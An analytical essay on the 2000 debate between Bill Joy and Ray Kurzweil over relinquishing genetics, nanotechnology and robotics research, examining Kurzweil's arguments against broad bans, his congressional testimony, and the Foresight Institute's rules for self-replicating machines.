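# Ray Kurzweil's case against giving up whole fields of technology

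## Bill Joy's call to give up whole fields of research

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy asked researchers to stop pursuing the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because he thought they could lead to mass destruction or even human extinction. He made the case in an essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's worries, replied that October. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, but he thought that abandoning a whole field of technology was impossible and that trying to do so would make the dangers worse. People have since made both arguments in debates over whether to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

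Both men called the remedy relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge that leads to it, because it seems too dangerous. Much of their disagreement is about how far relinquishment should go. Total relinquishment means giving up modern technology as a whole. Broad relinquishment means giving up an entire field, such as nanotechnology, but keeping everything else. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular designs, experiments or publications while other work in the field continues.

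Joy got some of the attention because of his position. Markoff (2000), in a news report on the essay, observed that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and become its chief scientist in 1998 (Dixon, 2000). Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind and later founded several AI companies.

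### From a hotel bar to the cover of *Wired*

Joy and Kurzweil met in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, a technology conference where both were speaking. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from an earlier panel. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate and that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear a strong case for it from someone whose record he respected.

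Kurzweil gave Joy part of the text of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. After reading it, Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. The passage that troubled him most describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy didn't learn until he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but admits that he saw some merit in the reasoning of that one passage.

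A second conversation changed his mind about timing. For about ten years Joy had set nanotechnology aside, because physicists had persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Until then Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, to run out around 2010. Now he expected it to last until about 2030 and to deliver personal computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000. (That is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months.)

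Joy gave a first, brief version of the argument on 2 October 1999 to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He already described most of the danger, that powerful technologies are becoming small, portable and open to small groups, but he asked the Academy only for a discussion of what people want to become, not to give anything up. He first proposed relinquishment in the *Wired* essay five months later, and he never worked it out in as much detail as the danger.

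### How the argument runs

Joy groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR. Genetics here means engineering living organisms. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Its most ambitious version, wholly hypothetical in 2000, would use "assemblers", molecular machines that build products atom by atom. Robotics includes AI, up to machines that outdo people at everything. Joy treats these very different fields as one problem because an engineered organism, a nanoscale machine and a capable enough robot could each self-replicate.

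Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, something that copies itself can start from a single error or attack and spread until it meets some limit, and there may be no way to call it back. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy explained this to Walker using influenza. Someone sneezes, and the virus takes over part of the next person's body and uses it to make more copies. A bomb from a factory still needs a person to set it off. Joy knew the pattern from computer networks, where runaway copying can at most take down a machine or a service. He saw no such limit on the damage in the physical world. He took his worst case for genetics from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. For nanotechnology he drew on Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, from the mid-1980s, which imagined artificial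 "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario nanotechnologists call the gray goo problem.

Joy next considered who could do such a thing. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected GNR to require neither. If biologists come to design organisms on computers, and computers become a million times faster, then knowledge alone would be enough to make a weapon. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a term he coined. He told Joel Garreau, for the *Washington Post* report *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000), that the problem would be rogue individuals, where it had once been rogue states.

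Joy's argument depends largely on how many people could destroy civilisation. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that in the nuclear age two organisations could do so, the Soviet and American governments. He thought a world in which many companies had comparable power would be difficult to manage but not inconceivable. He did call it inconceivable for every person in the world to have that power. Joy gives no formula, but a simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose a million people hold the means and each, independently, has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is then about 63 per cent. Screening out nearly all dangerous people would not help much if the number with access kept growing.

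Joy then turns to incentives. Governments had developed the weapons of the 20th century, largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and in competition with one another. Each advance was small and sensible on its own, so no single step looked like the one to refuse. His historical example is the Manhattan Project, which physicists joined for fear of a German bomb. They carried on after Germany had surrendered, mostly, Joy thinks, because the first test was so close. They ran it even though an early calculation by the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere; a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million. If physicists on a single government project could not stop once their reason for joining was gone, Joy had little cause to expect competing companies to hold back. The example is also awkward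 for him, because it shows how hard it is to stop even when someone is in charge.

Joy also needs to rule out defence, since otherwise the obvious answer to a dangerous technology is a protective one. He argues first that defence, unlike attack, has to be perfect. Walker records him saying that a defender must stop every virus, including unknown ones, which would take a perfect immune system. Second, Joy argues that a shield strong enough to work would itself be dangerous. Drexler had proposed an active nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replies that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke's judgement that a national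 umbrella of that kind was nonsense. He dismisses flight into space too, because it would abandon most people on Earth and might carry the same dangers along.

Joy supports some of these steps better than others. His point about replication is strong for genetics, where organisms that copy themselves already exist, but weaker for nanotechnology and robotics. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but none had happened by the end of 2020. For robotics, he asserts without argument that an intelligent robot is a small step away from a robot species. His case against defence is the weakest. After discussing missiles and Drexler's shield, he says in one sentence that similar difficulties apply to genetic engineering and robotics, and he never examines vaccines, drugs or disease surveillance. Yet his conclusion that relinquishment is the only realistic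 alternative depends on that sentence as much as on anything else in the essay.

He was also unsure whom he feared most. He told Salon that "crazy people" worried him but commercial companies did not. In the same year, he told Walker that he worried less about a film-style megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen result. The difference matters for policy because rules for laboratories and firms might catch a careless business, but only keeping the knowledge or the tools out of general reach can stop a lone attacker.

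### What he asked for

Joy defines relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than arms control, which usually forbids weapons but not the science behind them. Joy accepts that forgoing knowledge conflicts with the fundamental value of open inquiry, but he argues that if unlimited access to knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, common sense requires people to re-examine even that value.

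Joy also wants a system for verifying that laboratories and companies have stopped the research. It would resemble the arrangements for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would need new forms of protection for their intellectual property before they would accept so much transparency. He wants scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they suffer personally for it. He links this to a call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

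In the last third of the essay, Joy also replies to the charge that none of this can be done. He first cites the unilateral American renunciation of biological weapons, which rested on reasoning close to his own, that the weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy hopes that such agreements could become a habit. He suggests nuclear weapons as the next case, and notes that a cut to 100 warheads worldwide would remove the threat of extinction and be considerably easier than abolition.

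Joy says that verification is a difficult problem but not an unsolvable one, though he also gives most of the reasons to doubt this. He writes that the situation in 1945 was simpler because nuclear technology separated reasonably well into civil and military uses and radioactivity is easy to measure. GNR technologies do not separate in that way. Joy himself says that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, which implies that a ban on GNR work would be hard to verify. His model, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, was also weak. It had no inspectorate when he wrote, and negotiators were still arguing over whether to create one. He also recounts that the United Nations never adopted a 1946 plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

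Joy's reply to fatalism is better. Some people had told him that nothing could be done and that everyone should go faster; others, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcomed machines as humanity's evolutionary successors. Joy told Salon that these were the same argument, and that history contradicts both. People designed constitutions and economic systems, and most Western societies pay for a social safety net although business would run more efficiently without one. Societies can therefore choose collectively to put other goals ahead of profit. This does not show that rival states and thousands of laboratories would do so here, and Joy claims only that it is not yet too late and that nobody has tried.

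Joy sounded even less hopeful in interviews. When Markoff interviewed him in the week before publication, he doubted that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression, he began to talk about Sun as an ethical innovator, stumbled, and said that he was trailing off. A month later he told Salon that any action was a very long way off and that luck might be an important factor. He had named seven differences between the new technologies and nuclear technology, all of which he said make regulation harder. They include the speed of progress, the blurred line between machines and living things, and the impossibility of foreseeing outcomes in detail.

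### How broad was the proposal?

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, describes Joy's relinquishment as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research". Nearly all of Kurzweil's objections assume this broad relinquishment. Joy himself writes more narrowly of technologies that are "too dangerous", of "certain" kinds of knowledge, and of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies". He expects inspectors to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, which makes sense only if some legitimate work goes on in the same fields. He approves of golden rice if its developers take proper care, and he told Salon that people in genetic engineering were "doing really good stuff". The Register (2000), reporting on the essay in the week it appeared, also took him to mean certain technologies.

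Other evidence supports Kurzweil. Joy never names a GNR design, experiment or class of organism in the essay that researchers should give up, and he approves of golden rice without drawing from it any general test of what they may keep. He says that people would first have to agree on what they want and where they are headed, and only then "might understand what we can and should relinquish". He names three whole fields but doesn't specify which work within them would become illegal. When Walker asked Joy whether he saw a political movement capable of constraining the entire sector of technological development, Joy answered that it would be very rational. Dixon, a sympathetic reporter, also understood him to be raising the possibility of relinquishing research and progress "in these areas".

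Joy's premises lead in the same direction. If knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction, banning a particular device achieves little while journals go on publishing how to build it, so the research has to be restricted too. Joy also believes that nobody can tell beforehand which line of research will yield the dangerous knowledge, so the restriction would have to cover a good deal of harmless research as well. Kurzweil therefore overstates what Joy wrote, but he is fair about where the argument leads. He seems to have partly recognised this, because later in the same reply he describes their disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

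In interviews, Joy proposed much more modest measures. He told Salon that something would have to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools, and suggested an unpublished patent, which would let a company study a virus without telling the world how it works. He immediately doubted the idea, comparing a secret patent to a trial in which the accused does not know the charge. In December 2003 he told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything in the essay but wanted scientific communities to police themselves rather than have government enforce it. He said he had deliberately left out solutions because they would have made the essay less striking. He had also written a book of prescriptions but held it back because they did not satisfy him.

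Joy made more definite proposals the following year. He wanted businesses to insure themselves against catastrophe when their peers judged their research risky, and he wanted guilds of scientists to have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, according to a *New York Times* profile summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Proceed With Caution* (2004). In the same profile, which John Heron excerpted for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, Joy gave the genetic code of plague or influenza as something that people should not be able simply to obtain. Measures like these are fine-grained relinquishment, and they would not require giving up genetics as a field. Joy's estimate of the danger had not fallen, and he put the probability of a "civilization-changing event" in double digits, perhaps as high as 50 per cent.

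### Two other reasons to stop

The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a different reason for restraint in *Enough* (2003). He argued that rich societies already have enough wealth and technological power, and that they should decline further technology where it would change what human beings are. His main target was germline engineering, which alters genes that pass to all later generations; he accepted gene therapy for patients who are already ill. Joy's case weakens if catastrophe turns out to be unlikely, but McKibben would object to engineered children even if the procedure were perfectly safe, because he thought a person whose parents had bought her talents could never be sure that her achievements were her own. However, McKibben has to say for whom existing technology is enough, a question Joy can mostly avoid. Their views still overlap, since Joy told Reiss that clean water would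 do more against disease than high-tech medicine, and that helping the world's poor does not take much economic growth.

Kaczynski took the most extreme position, total relinquishment, because he thought technology was a single system whose good parts nobody could keep without the bad. Joy adopted Kaczynski's warning about dependence on machines but not his programme, and he credits the Industrial Revolution with immeasurably improving everyone's life.

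### The exchange in dates

- **April 2000:** *Wired* publishes Joy's essay.
- **October 2000:** Kurzweil's reply appears in the trade magazine *Interactive Week*.
- **April 2003:** Kurzweil testifies on the societal implications of nanotechnology before the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives.
- **September 2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, with a chapter that extends his reply to Joy.
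- **October 2005:** Joy and Kurzweil jointly write an opinion article in the *New York Times* against the US government's publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.
- **April 2023:** Kurzweil publishes a letter setting out his objections to a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

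## Kurzweil's argument against giving up whole fields

Kurzweil accepts most of what Joy says about the danger and rejects only his remedy of giving up whole fields of technology. In his October 2000 reply, he writes that he shares Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and helped bring them to Joy's attention. He adds that in public debates he often ends up defending Joy against people who think the technologies are impossible.

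Five years later, in *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated how quickly gray goo could consume everything alive. By his estimate, the Earth's living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms, and one replicating nanobot, a robot of molecular size, would contain about 10^6. Consuming all of that carbon would therefore take about 10^39 nanobots, or 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, a figure he takes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, this would take about three and a half hours. In practice it would probably take weeks, because such small machines travel slowly. But an attacker could first spread them thinly around the world and then set off the last fifty doublings everywhere at once, which would take about ninety minutes. Nobody has built such a nanobot, so the inputs are guesses,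 though Kurzweil says that only their rough size matters. He also thinks that intelligence is inherently impossible to control and that nobody can yet guarantee that a future AI will share human values.

Kurzweil had practised a little restraint himself. While writing *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the mid-1980s, he worried that people with fairly ordinary equipment could engineer new diseases, and he left the subject out to avoid giving anyone ideas. Some critics later complained that the book ignored technology's pitfalls, and he thought the complaint was reasonable.

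Kurzweil says the issue is the level at which to apply relinquishment. He calls total relinquishment, Kaczynski's position, neither desirable nor feasible. He supports some fine-grained relinquishment, such as limits on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, together with a programme of defensive research. The argument below is against broad relinquishment, which means giving up whole fields.

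### The argument in ten premises

Kurzweil never numbers his steps, and he spread them over several texts. Together they lead to two conclusions. His first conclusion is that a society cannot give up a whole field, for these reasons:

1. Trends that run through all of technology lead to each field. Kurzweil calls nanotechnology the inevitable result of miniaturization. When he gave evidence to Congress, Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, estimated that electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each linear dimension every decade. In 2005 he argued in the same way that brain research, better algorithms and cheaper computing make human-level AI inevitable.
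2. Many separate projects advance a field, in hundreds of small steps that are each harmless. There is no central programme for anyone to shut down.
3. Competition punishes whoever stops. Giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
4. The fields depend on one another so closely that giving up one would mean giving up nearly all technical development.
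5. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce that.
6. Such a government is unlikely, because decentralized communication spreads power. Kurzweil credits the defeat of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev to a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers.

His second conclusion is that trying to give up a field would do harm:

7. People would lose cures and wealth. Kurzweil asks whether anyone should tell cancer patients that their treatments are off because someone might one day misuse the same techniques.
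8. Research would go underground and continue there without ethics or regulation.
9. The least responsible groups would then hold the dangerous expertise.
10. Responsible researchers would lose easy access to the tools they need to build defences.

The first conclusion is the inevitability claim, that only a worldwide tyranny could stop a field fed by so many projects and incentives. The last three premises make up the underground claim. The entanglement claim, that a technology's benefits and dangers rest on the same knowledge, supports both conclusions. Because of this entanglement, Kurzweil thinks that a ban on one field would spread to the others and that the cures would be lost along with the weapons.

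### What Kurzweil takes from Kaczynski

To support the entanglement claim, Kurzweil quotes a passage that he at first attributes only to "one observer". According to the passage, modern technology is a unified system, and nobody can get rid of its bad parts and keep the good ones. The example is medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich and technologically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil then reveals that the observer is Kaczynski. He had delayed the attribution in much the same way in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which startled Joy. He says readers may properly resist Kaczynski as an authority, but that Kaczynski is right about how deeply entangled the benefits and risks are.

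Kaczynski thinks the industrial system does more harm than good and concludes that people should bring all of it down. Kurzweil thinks it does far more good than harm, and asks how many people would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that nearly everyone led two centuries ago. This is a strong reply to Kaczynski but a weaker one to Joy, who agrees that industry has improved everyone's life but fears a catastrophe with no precedent in those two centuries. Kurzweil himself says that people cannot rely on trial and error where a mistake could end the species. We can therefore learn little from a good record so far about the risk that he and Joy both describe.

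The passage also supports less than Kurzweil needs. Kaczynski plausibly says that medicine would suffer without chemistry or computing, but this shows only that fields depend on each other, not that the same piece of research can produce both a cure and a weapon. Kurzweil gave a better example of that when he told Congress that the techniques that could save millions of people from cancer might also help a terrorist engineer a disease.

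Kurzweil also cannot accept everything Kaczynski says. If people could not remove any bad part of technology, they could not ban self-replicating nanobots, and Kurzweil wants something close to such a ban. He must therefore hold that people cannot separate the benefits of a whole field from its dangers but can do so for a particular design. This position is reasonable, but Kaczynski's passage does not support the claim about designs, and Kurzweil never says where between a field and a design the separation becomes possible.

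### Is a field really unstoppable?

Miniaturization is Kurzweil's favourite evidence for inevitability, but this argument depends on what "nanotechnology" means. He testified that people were by then using the word for almost anything with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres, and that ordinary electronics already had features below that size. Nobody could give up nanotechnology in this sense without giving up the computer industry. But Joy feared molecular machines that copy themselves. According to the official record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, warned that people were using one word for two very different things. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told the committee that none of the technical challenges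 in the federal research programme involved self-replicating machines.

Kurzweil, however, argued at the hearing that engineers would need self-replication to turn molecule-sized devices into useful quantities of anything. By 2005 he had partly withdrawn this claim, reporting that Drexler, Freitas and others had shown how to design molecular factories that could not produce self-replicating devices. He still expects replicators, because he thinks space exploration and defence against hostile nanobots will eventually require them and armies will probably want them. He may be right, but a government could refuse to let its army build a replicator, or a treaty could forbid it, whereas no one ever decided that all of industry should make its parts smaller. The miniaturization trend is therefore strong evidence that small parts are inevitable, but it gives little reason to think the dangerous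 machines are too.

Part of Kurzweil's evidence about competition comes from his own speech recognition company. Customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the current price for the previous version of its software, and the company could not even give away the version before that. Some rivals that fell behind went out of business. He told the committee that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop this. The example shows convincingly that a single firm can't safely stop while its rivals go on, but it doesn't cover a rule that binds them all. Kurzweil's own complaint about drug regulation suggests what might happen under such a rule. He says in the 2005 chapter that the approval process delays new health technologies in the United States by five to ten years, with comparable delays in other countries. If that is right, democracies already hold back a competitive and very profitable industry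 for years at a time without tyranny or economic suicide.

The harder problem is competition between countries, since no government can write a rule for all of them. Peterson made this case more carefully than Kurzweil did. She told the committee that nanotechnology research was already international, that governments expected both military and economic advantages from it, and that law-abiding nations that chose to delay would lose the lead to others. Her argument does not depend on claims about totalitarianism or secret research, because rival laboratories could work openly in another country.

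The political theorist Langdon Winner, also a witness, objected to the word "inevitable". He said that no technological change is foreordained, and that promoters of new technologies had long used the word to suggest that the public had no legitimate part in the decision. In his account, a technology spreads only if a broad coalition agrees to accept it. He gave the example of nuclear power in the United States, where insiders had avoided discussing costs, safety and waste in public. When those problems came out in the 1970s and 1980s, support collapsed and the country stopped building plants. He also pointed to European countries' refusal to buy genetically modified food from the United States. Kurzweil could fairly reply that neither case ended a field worldwide. Yet he told the committee that there had been a "complete breakdown" over genetically modified organisms in Europe, and he supported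 public discussion of nanotechnology partly to avoid another one. He evidently thought that voters in free countries could do serious damage to a field.

Kurzweil answers in the 2005 chapter that such setbacks are temporary. He says that opposition to modified crops has caused delays, but that the crops will prevail because they solve such large problems. This weakens the inevitability claim a good deal. He is now predicting only that somebody will eventually develop the technology, which could still happen after a delay of ten or thirty years. Such a delay could matter a great deal if people used the time to prepare defences. The weaker claim also leaves open whether a moratorium, a temporary and agreed halt, could hold long enough to be useful.

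The committee holding the hearing was considering a bill to set up a federal nanotechnology research programme. Winner asked why taxpayers should pay for work that might produce a race of "post-humans", and said he hoped nanotechnology would never produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil guessed that this would take 26 years. Companies might have done much of the research anyway, but Congress could have slowed some of it by not funding it.

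Kurzweil's forecasts also count against his premise that tyranny is unlikely. In 2005 he warned that a government could one day put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a population's food or water and use them to watch, and even control, what people think. Peterson also listed surveillance by nanoscale sensors among the dangers of nanotechnology. If they are right, worldwide tyranny may become easier as the technology improves, even though fax machines and personal computers may well have helped people bring down old regimes. Giving up a field would then be possible after all, though by means that almost nobody would want.

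### Can giving up a field be both impossible and harmful?

Kurzweil's two conclusions conflict as stated. If nobody can give up a field, nobody will lose all of its benefits by doing so. The cancer patients in his example will get their treatments because the research will continue. A ban that everyone ignored would have little effect, while one that everyone obeyed would prevent all the cures but leave no one working underground. His warning about greater danger must therefore concern partial compliance, where conscientious laboratories stop and others continue. This reading fits his testimony, where he says that any broad "attempt" to relinquish nanotechnology would make the dangers worse.

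Kurzweil's claims that a ban would fail and that it would do harm are compatible, but they need different evidence. Examples of people evading bans support the first. To support the second, he has to show that a ban which some people evade leaves the world in more danger than no ban, which is much harder. A ban could help without stopping all hidden research. Suppose it cut the pace of hidden work to a fifth and the pace of defensive work to a half. Attackers would fall further behind defenders than they would have without the ban. If the two figures were reversed, the ban would be a disaster. Kurzweil estimates neither figure. He says that development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but a secret laboratory would have to do without open journals, ordinary suppliers and most of the people it would like to hire.

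Kurzweil makes this problem worse by arguing that a field is unstoppable because tens of thousands of projects across a rich economy push it forward. If progress depends on so much activity, a few hidden terrorist groups could not keep it up alone. Kaczynski implies the same when he writes that only a technologically advanced society can supply the equipment for advanced medicine.

He can escape this difficulty for genetics but hardly for nanotechnology. In 2005 he said that a college bioengineering laboratory could already make a pathogen potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If so, a ban on further research would not remove that ability, and it would deny new tools to people working on drugs and vaccines. Molecular nanotechnology did not yet exist, and he thought its most dramatic capabilities were still a couple of decades away. Peterson told the committee that a project to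 develop it would at that time have to be large, and therefore visible and fairly easy to monitor, but that monitoring would get harder as the necessary tools spread. She took this as a reason for democracies to start such a project quickly, but it is an equally good reason to think that a ban would have been easiest to enforce early on. Nanotechnology is Kurzweil's main example of a field that nobody can stop, yet it gives little support to the idea that a banned field could flourish underground.

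The two conclusions are largely independent, so someone who refutes one must still answer the other. The table shows what happens to each conclusion if a premise is false.

| If this premise is false | A field is impossible to give up | Trying does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes whoever stops | Much weaker, because firms and states could agree to stop | Still stands |
| Giving up one field means giving up nearly all technology | Much weaker, because a ban would not need tyranny to enforce it | Still stands, but the loss is smaller |
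| Only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a ban | Fails | Still stands |
| Worldwide tyranny is unlikely | Fails, though the means would be terrible | Still stands |
| People would lose cures and wealth | Still stands | Rests on the underground claim alone |
| Research would go underground and leave defenders behind | Still stands | Rests on lost benefits, which people must weigh against a lower risk |

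The bottom row matters most for the dispute with Joy. Losing cures is a real harm, but it does not make the world more dangerous unless the missing treatments were also needed as defences. If the underground claim fails, Kurzweil can still say that a ban does too much harm, but not that it defeats its own purpose. The choice then depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which Joy would much rather argue about.

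Kurzweil's premises may also count against the narrow bans he defends. A terrorist can ignore a ban on self-replicating nanobots as easily as a ban on nanotechnology, and a country that respects either one may lose ground to a country that doesn't. Kurzweil acknowledges in 2005 that a determined adversary could defeat the safeguards against replication. To defend narrow bans and still reject broad ones, he has to argue that narrow bans leave honest researchers with nearly all their tools, so they can go on building defences. His case therefore depends on the premise about defenders more than it appears to. Without that premise, he would have a good economic reason to prefer narrow bans but no reason to think them safer.

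### How the argument changed

Kurzweil reused much of the same wording for years. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he repeats the points about economic suicide, miniaturization and research going underground almost word for word. But the three main versions differ, sometimes substantially.

| | October 2000 | April 2003 | September 2005 |
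|---|---|---|---|
| Main opponent | Joy | Joy, with McKibben added | McKibben and "Luddite" environmentalists |
| Rate of miniaturization, per dimension per decade | No figure | Factor of 5.6 | Factor of about 4 |
| What it would take to stop a field | Not discussed | A totalitarian society, contrary to American values | A worldwide totalitarian system, which is unlikely and would probably fail to avert the danger |
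| Who gains from a ban | Terrorists, with a monopoly | Terrorists, with all the expertise | Rogue states, with most of the expertise |
| When an ordinary laboratory could make a devastating pathogen | Soon | Soon, and advanced laboratories already can | Since the 1980s |

The largest addition to Kurzweil's argument after 2000 is the premise about totalitarianism. His 2000 reply calls broad relinquishment "untenable" because of miniaturization and competition, but doesn't discuss what kind of government could enforce it or mention defenders losing their tools. In 2003 he told Congress that society could not give up nanotechnology without essentially giving up all technology, and that this would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". He objected then on moral grounds, saying such a system would conflict with American values. In a short section of the 2005 chapter, "Totalitarian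 Relinquishment", he adds that this outcome is unlikely and that even a worldwide totalitarian system would probably fail to prevent disaster, because the remaining underground activity would favour destructive uses.

That last step is difficult to accept. Kurzweil imagines a government powerful enough to end progress everywhere in the world but too weak to find the laboratories that matter. Such a government is possible, since hiding one laboratory is easier than hiding an industry, but he would need to argue for it, and he gives the point only a few sentences. He was still using the argument in 2009, at the Singularity Summit in New York. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he reduced his case there to three points: people would lose great benefits, only totalitarian governments could enforce relinquishment, and the technologies would go underground. He said that the last two were the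 message of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the reporter suggested that he read the book again. The novel's world government does restrict science, which fits Kurzweil's second point, but it stays firmly in power and no secret researchers threaten it.

Kurzweil also changed opponents between 2000 and 2005. In the 2000 reply, he called relinquishment Joy's most controversial recommendation. He kept the sentence in 2005 but attributed the recommendation to "relinquishment advocates such as Bill McKibben". Kurzweil writes in 2005 that Joy had told him in a private e-mail that broad relinquishment was a misinterpretation and had never been his intent. Joy wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous, for example by prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology, and he wanted scientists to keep the gene sequences of pathogens off the internet. Kurzweil agreed with both proposals,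 with two exceptions to the first. By then Joy was a venture capitalist whose investments included nanotechnology for renewable energy.

Joy wrote his e-mail after five years of criticism, and his essay's reasoning does point towards wide restrictions on research, so the e-mail doesn't settle what the essay meant. But it does mean that by 2005 Kurzweil was arguing against a position that its best-known supposed advocate had disowned. McKibben is an imperfect replacement for Joy as that advocate. Kurzweil describes him as wanting to give up broad areas such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, or even all technology, and some of McKibben's more sweeping sentences can be read that way. But McKibben accepted gene therapy for the sick, so a reply about cancelled cancer treatments largely doesn't address his position.

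Two of the smaller changes affect the argument's strength. Kurzweil was wise to reduce "a monopoly on deadly expertise" to "most of the expertise", because the weaker phrase allows that governments and some defenders would keep working, though it also makes the result of a ban less obviously disastrous. The changing date for dangerous pathogens is harder to explain. In 2000 he wrote that the means would "soon" exist in a routine laboratory, and in 2005 that they had existed since the 1980s. The 2005 version helps the underground claim, since nobody can give up an ability that thousands of people already have. But it also means the ability had been widespread for about twenty years without the catastrophe both men feared, which should lower our estimate of how quickly access leads to disaster.

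In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), published a year after his letter against an AI pause, Kurzweil gives the dangers a twenty-page chapter called "Peril". The chapter on how technology has improved life is about four times as long. In the introduction he restates the trend behind his belief in inevitability, that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it did in 2005. Nanotechnology has gone less well. He had told Congress that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, but in the new book the nanotechnology that is to expand people's brains will still arrive only "eventually". The computing figures are good evidence that the trend continues when governments and companies want it to. They are much weaker evidence about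 whether anyone could stop it, because nobody made a worldwide effort to do so in those years.

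## What Kurzweil would restrict and what he would build for defence

If Kurzweil is right that nobody can stop a whole field, people will still have to live with whatever it produces, which by his own account could include a machine able to destroy all life in ninety minutes. In place of Joy's remedy, which he rejects, he proposes fine-grained relinquishment of a few designs and government spending on defensive development, meaning technologies that detect, block or repair the harm other technologies can do. The restrictions deal mainly with accidents, and the defences mainly with deliberate attacks.

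### Rules for machines that copy themselves

Kurzweil's main example of a good restriction comes from the Foresight Institute. In February 1999, Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and nine others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. In the June 2000 version, the institute told developers that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It also told them to build in safeguards, such as making a device depend on a fuel that does not exist in nature or stop working after a set date. If a device carried its own blueprint, developers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense, which would prevent the device from evolving.

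Joy contributed to these rules. In May 2000, the institute invited him to a workshop on the draft, where he suggested requiring developers to take out insurance. His essay, published only weeks earlier, contained almost no fine-grained restrictions of this kind.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) makes two exceptions to the rule against replicators in nature. The first is for a planetary immune system, a population of nanobots spread through the environment to find and destroy hostile ones. This exception is very large, since it would eventually allow replicators all over the Earth. The second is for probes that would copy themselves while exploring other planetary systems.

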